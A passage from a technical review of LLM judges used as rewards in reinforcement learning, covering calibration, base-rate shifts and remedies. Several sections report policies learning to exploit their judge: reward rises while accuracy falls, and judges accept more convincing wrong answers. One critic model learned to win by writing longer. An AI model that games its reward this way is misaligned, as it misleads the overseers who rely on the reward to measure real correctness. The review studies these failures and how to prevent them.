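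Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their judge on responses of which 36% were correct, which is odds of 0.5625. In a later run on hard problems, 17% were correct, which is odds of 0.205. All odds should therefore shrink by a factor of 0.364. A score of 0.50 has odds of 1, so it should become $0.364/1.364 \approx 0.27$. The table also shows what the scores should be if 60% of responses are correct:

| Score fitted at 36% correct | Should be, at 17% correct | Should be, at 60% correct |
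|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Platt scaling works on the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds means adding a constant to the intercept $b$:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

For the hard problems, $b$ moves from −0.556 to −1.566, and the slope $a$ stays the same.

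The new intercept changes the distances between scores but not their order, as does any Platt fit with a positive slope. The gap between scores of 0.90 and 0.50 grows from 0.40 to 0.50, and the gap between 0.50 and 0.10 shrinks from 0.40 to 0.23. Under Dr. GRPO, the policy would learn more from differences among high-scoring responses and less from differences among low-scoring ones.

AUROC compares correct responses with wrong ones, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. If it changes when the base rate does, the assumption has failed and a new intercept won't be enough.

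### Drift over 100 steps

Agnihotri and Kapoor recorded whether each response in their main training runs was actually correct, which let them check the judges on the policy's own changing output. They had fitted both judges on answers from four other models and then frozen them. Each column covers the 25,600 responses from one run:

| | Decision judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
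| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges were underconfident, as expected from the change in base rate. Before training, the policy answered correctly in at least half of its attempts on 3,826 of the 5,584 problems, so its share of correct answers was probably well above the 36% in the fitting set. The decision judge also separated correct from incorrect answers better here, with an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 0.877 on the mathematics responses used for fitting. This probably kept the underconfidence small.

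The last row is the best evidence against gradual decay, because the gap stayed in this range for the whole run. But the run lasted only 100 steps of 32 problems each, and those 3,200 problems are less than one pass through the data. The policy also improved only modestly, and its judge was much larger. We can't infer from this run what happens after 1,000 steps, when the most stable majority-vote run of He and colleagues collapsed, or what happens if the policy is as capable as its judge. The hard-problem run was even shorter, at 50 steps.

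Reinforcement learning can change a policy's output much more than this. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages, trained on four kinds of automatically checked tasks. The rewards didn't require the model to answer in the language of the request. On questions about passages in Indian languages, the share it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. If a judge had been fitted on the earlier answers, the fitting set would have contained few responses like the later ones.

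### Harder problems

For the hard-problem run, Agnihotri and Kapoor used the 1,758 training problems that the untrained policy solved in at most three of eight attempts. They also gave credit for partial progress. The judge estimated which step of a solution contained the first error, and the expected share of steps before it is the progress $g$. With $r$ as the calibrated probability that the final answer is correct, the reward was

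$$r + (1-r)\cdot 0.5\,g$$

In a further run, the answer key replaced $r$, and failed attempts still got credit for progress. Accuracy after 50 steps, in percent:

| Reward | MATH500 | Hardest level of MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 44.8 |
| Judge only | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| Answer key, with progress credit from the judge | 75.7 | 52.1 |

The judge's reward helped, but less than the answer key did. The MATH500 score was 1.2 points lower with the judge (95% interval for the difference: −2.9 to +0.5). This could be noise, although accuracy on the training problems was also lower over the last ten steps (19.6% against 23.0%).

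The judge was overconfident. Its average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The ECE equalled this difference of 0.11, so the scores were too high in practically every bin. The AUROC was 0.89, close to the 0.877 on the fitting responses. Both results suggest that little changed except the base rate.

A rough calculation supports this. Agnihotri and Kapoor report average rewards of 0.73 for correct answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. With 17% of answers correct, these would average 0.46, not 0.28, so they probably include the credit for progress. Progress on failed attempts averaged 0.51 in a separate test. Removing that much credit leaves a probability of about 0.21 for wrong answers, so correct ones must average about 0.63 to give the overall average of 0.28. If 36% of answers were correct, the same scores would average $0.36\times0.63+0.64\times0.21\approx0.36$,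 which matches the share of correct answers. Lowering the intercept by 1.01 should remove most of the overconfidence.

It's less clear that refitting would improve the policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the overconfidence for the weaker result and suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers, but they haven't tested this. A lower intercept would reduce the scores of correct answers as well as wrong ones, so it wouldn't necessarily widen the margin between them. The margin is also narrow partly because the progress credit gives failed attempts extra reward.

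### Other subjects

To test a change of domain, Agnihotri and Kapoor took the Platt fit from mathematics and applied it to 1,024 fixed responses in each of four other areas. MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and MBPP+ asks for short Python programs. The table shows ECE before and after applying the mathematics fit:

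| Domain | Share correct | Decision judge, raw | Decision judge, fitted | Softmax judge, raw | Softmax judge, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 36% | 0.084 | 0.048 | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| IFEval | 50% | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| GPQA | 39% | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| MBPP+ | 60% | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit helped the decision judge in every domain but hurt the softmax judge in every domain outside mathematics. The softmax judge's fit lowers scores much more than the decision judge's does. This suits a set with 36% correct answers, but is probably too large a reduction when half are correct.

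The decision judge was weakest on code, and the base rate can't explain why. The scores were fitted on mathematics, where 36% of answers were correct, so they should be too low for code, where 60% of programs were correct. But the fit turns a raw score of 0.9 into 0.85, and only 74% of programs with raw scores above 0.9 were correct. Raising the intercept to match the higher base rate would turn that 0.85 into 0.94 and make the error worse. The assumption behind the intercept repair fails because the judge gives high scores to too many wrong programs. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to the model reading code without running it, so it can't see that a program will fail a hidden test.

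Refitting both parameters on 100 labelled programs reduced the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. For GPQA, 100 labels reduced it from 0.088 to 0.075. No policy was trained on any of these four domains, so the results show how calibration transfers between fixed sets of responses, not how it changes during training.

A judge tuned on a few examples can seem much more accurate than it is, even within one kind of task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality on a five-point scale. After its developers tuned its instructions on 15 code directories, it matched the reference ratings on 80% of them. On all 54 directories, it matched on 51.9%, compared with 46.3% under the original instructions. If the 54 include the tuning set, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Engineers rated 15 directories, while a model tuned to their ratings rated the other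 39, so the drop reflects both overfitting and a change in raters.

### When the policy's mistakes become harder to spot

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but a judge is more likely to miss them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check each other's solutions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Youden's J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so its upper bound fell from 0.68 to 0.17.

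Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while stronger models tend to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. They compared the models only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so the stronger models' errors didn't come from a different set of problems.

Harder problems made the judges reject more correct answers, so the policy missed rewards it should have earned. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own answer is more often wrong on hard problems. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the judges accepted, whereas a stronger policy gets more wrong answers rewarded.

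Zhou and colleagues compared different models at one point in time. A policy in training also learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. The reward kept rising, but the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth fell steadily. The policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while training with the answer key reached 77.3%. With a weaker judge, the decline came sooner.

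*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar contrast in medicine, where judges checked responses against lists of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that when a weak judge newly marked criteria as met during training, the share it marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

### Is it the gap or the judge?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If this gap causes the problem, a judge that is safe today will fail once the policy improves enough. But weakening a judge both widens the gap and makes the judge worse, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

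Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with several frozen judges. Wang fitted each judge with Platt scaling on the policies' own responses before training, and set a threshold at which it accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows half of the 12 combinations. The last column gives the step by which the judge had come to accept 30% of the share of wrong answers that it originally rejected:

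| Judge | Policy | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Step at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% | 54% | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 14 |

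The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge took 17 steps, while the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge took 45, even though the 3B judge has the larger advantage over its policy in both size (6.3 times against 4.9) and measured skill. If the gap between judge and policy decided the speed, the first pair should have taken at least as long as the second. Over all 12 combinations, a higher initial AUROC went with a smaller eventual rise in false positives (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The gap was more weakly correlated with that rise (−0.30), and the interval includes zero.

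This favours the judge's own quality as the explanation, but Wang notes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a policy that is more capable than its judge, the case Kenton and colleagues studied. Judge size alone was also a poor guide, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting very different shares of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers.

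All these judges started with a Platt fit on the right policy's responses, so good initial calibration doesn't prevent this kind of decay. Average accuracy on new problems rose by at most four points in any combination, and it fell from 33% to 9% with the weakest judge in the table. With the answer key as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points but the 0.5B policy showed no clear gain, so the judges weren't the cause of the smaller policy's lack of progress.

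Wang found that weak judges can fail in well under 100 steps, so Agnihotri and Kapoor's stable run was long enough to be a meaningful test. But Wang's runs used ordinary GRPO with no KL penalty, which makes them a harsher test than Agnihotri and Kapoor's.

### A judge that changes with the policy

A frozen judge at least scores the same way throughout training. If the policy judges itself with its current parameters, training changes both its responses and how it scores them. *What Is Missing* (2026) hypothesizes that a changing judge makes training less stable.

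Calibration may worsen as the policy changes, partly because reinforcement learning makes models more confident even when the rewards are correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and an answer key, and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Ordinary ECE can improve just because the model gets more answers right, so they measured overconfidence with a version that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance of the confidence scores fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which made the scores less useful for telling responses apart.

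Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two goals. If confident responses are more often correct, making correct responses more probable also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model should lower. But they derive this by treating accuracy as a fixed target, when accuracy also rises. Suppose correct responses have a confidence of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Moving ten percentage points of probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises accuracy by ten points and average confidence by only one, so overconfidence shrinks. A 0.10 rise in average confidence must therefore come mostly from higher confidence in individual responses, both right and wrong.

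Any reward based on the policy's own confidence has this problem. Changing the intercept can't fix it, because wrong responses no longer get the scores they used to.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes training reasoning and confidence separately. The model writes its solution and then states its confidence. The solution tokens get a reward for correctness, and the confidence tokens get a reward for matching the outcome and the share of correct answers in the group. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the untrained model, and accuracy was about as high as with ordinary GRPO. Calculating the share of correct answers requires an answer key. If vote shares replaced that share, the model would learn to be confident whenever its answers agree.

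A frozen judge can also accept more wrong answers as the policy trains if both start from the same model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Qwen3 policies on their own judgements and had a copy of each original model judge the policy's wrong answers. After one round of training, the share accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion one and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion one, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers. The share rose from 48% to 57% for Llama and from 76% to 92% for Gemma.

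A policy can get better at judging its own responses during training if something outside the policy checks its judgements. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters to judge the safety of its own responses, using a strong external judge as the reference. After about 100 steps, the policy and the judge agreed on about 89% of responses, and agreement kept rising. In mathematics, a rule-based checker supplied the reference, and responses chosen from sets of eight using the model's own verdicts scored 2.0 to 8.6 points above the average response.

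*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is an intermediate case. A software agent compared pairs of its own solutions that had already passed all tests. Every ten steps, the researchers compared 200 of its judgements with those of a stronger model. The F1 score for agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7. Late in training it declined somewhat, while the agent continued to improve. Inaccurate judgements do less harm here because the tests have already ruled out failing solutions.

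### What the remedies cost

The main remedies differ in how many labels they need and in whether anyone has tested them during training:

| Remedy | Labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the judge | None | Stable for 100 steps with a much larger judge, rapid decay with weaker ones |
| Move the intercept | 100 to 400 verdicts per adjustment | Follows from the arithmetic, no test during training |
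| Refit slope and intercept | About 100 verdicts per domain | Lower ECE on fixed responses, no test during training |
| Use true rewards on some prompts | Answers to 1% to 20% of prompts | Prevented collapse in several training studies |
| Stop early | Answers to about 200 problems | Avoids the decline but not the lower peak |

Freezing the judge takes no extra work and keeps it from becoming overconfident along with the policy. It does not stop the policy from learning to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Freezing works best with a judge that already ranks responses well. Wang's results suggest checking this by AUROC on the policy's own responses rather than by the judge's size.

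Moving the intercept requires the current base rate, which is the share of responses that are correct. If 17 of 100 labelled responses are correct, the 95% interval for the base rate is about 10% to 24%, and a score of 0.50 could be corrected to anywhere from 0.16 to 0.36. With 400 labels, the range of corrected values narrows to between 0.21 and 0.32.

One can also estimate the base rate without new labels, but this is risky. If correct answers average a score of $m_1$ and wrong ones $m_0$, the overall average $\bar s$ implies

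$$\pi = \frac{\bar s - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

With the approximate figures from the hard problems, the formula gives a base rate of $(0.28-0.21)/(0.63-0.21)\approx17\%$, which is correct. If the policy then learns to write more convincing wrong answers, and their average score rises from 0.21 to 0.40, the overall average becomes 0.44 and the formula gives a base rate of about 55%. The correction would then raise the scores when it should lower them. Without labels, this method can't distinguish a policy that has improved from one whose wrong answers have become more convincing.

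Refitting both parameters can correct for a judge whose high scores have become less reliable, as in the code example, but it can't supply information that the scores lack. *Who Drifted* (2026) fitted corrections to a cheap judge's scores on 600 responses and tested them on another 600, with a stronger judge as the reference. The corrections removed the cheap judge's general tendency to score too generously. The fitted slope was close to 1 for helpfulness but close to zero for verbosity, because the cheap judge's scores carried almost no information about verbosity.

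If a policy has learned to fool a judge, refitting the calibration would similarly bring the judge's scores closer together, so training with Dr. GRPO would stall instead of reinforcing errors.

When the judge's ranking has failed, the judge itself has to change. *PromptOps* (2026) treats the judge's instructions as something to maintain as the cases change, and warns that revising them to fix known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well. Retraining the judge is another option. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fine-tuned a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives during later training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. A fresh search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time. Envelope sampling could help choose which responses to label, because it looks for responses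 that training would make common.

**True rewards** have the strongest evidence, from the training runs by Rentschler and Roberts and by Wang and colleagues. The labels enter the update directly, so they remain useful when the judge's scores are no longer informative, but they require problems with reference answers.

The decision to stop early should depend on measured accuracy, because the judge's error rate isn't a good signal. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the error rate passed 30% before accuracy on the training problems peaked, so stopping then would have been too soon. Stopping at the peak also doesn't raise it. Kenton and colleagues raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, nearly half of the way to the result with the answer key, by training a critic to argue against each solution before the judge gave its verdict. The judge also stayed reliable for longer. They had to limit the critic's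 length because in early tests it learned to win by writing more.

The labelled problems used to decide when to stop can also help decide when to recalibrate, retrain or replace the judge. Sampling eight responses to each problem at every checkpoint would give estimates of the current base rate and the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. If only the base rate has changed, refitting the intercept is enough. If the judge accepts many more wrong answers than before, it needs to be retrained or replaced, and until then the policy should train on true rewards or not at all.
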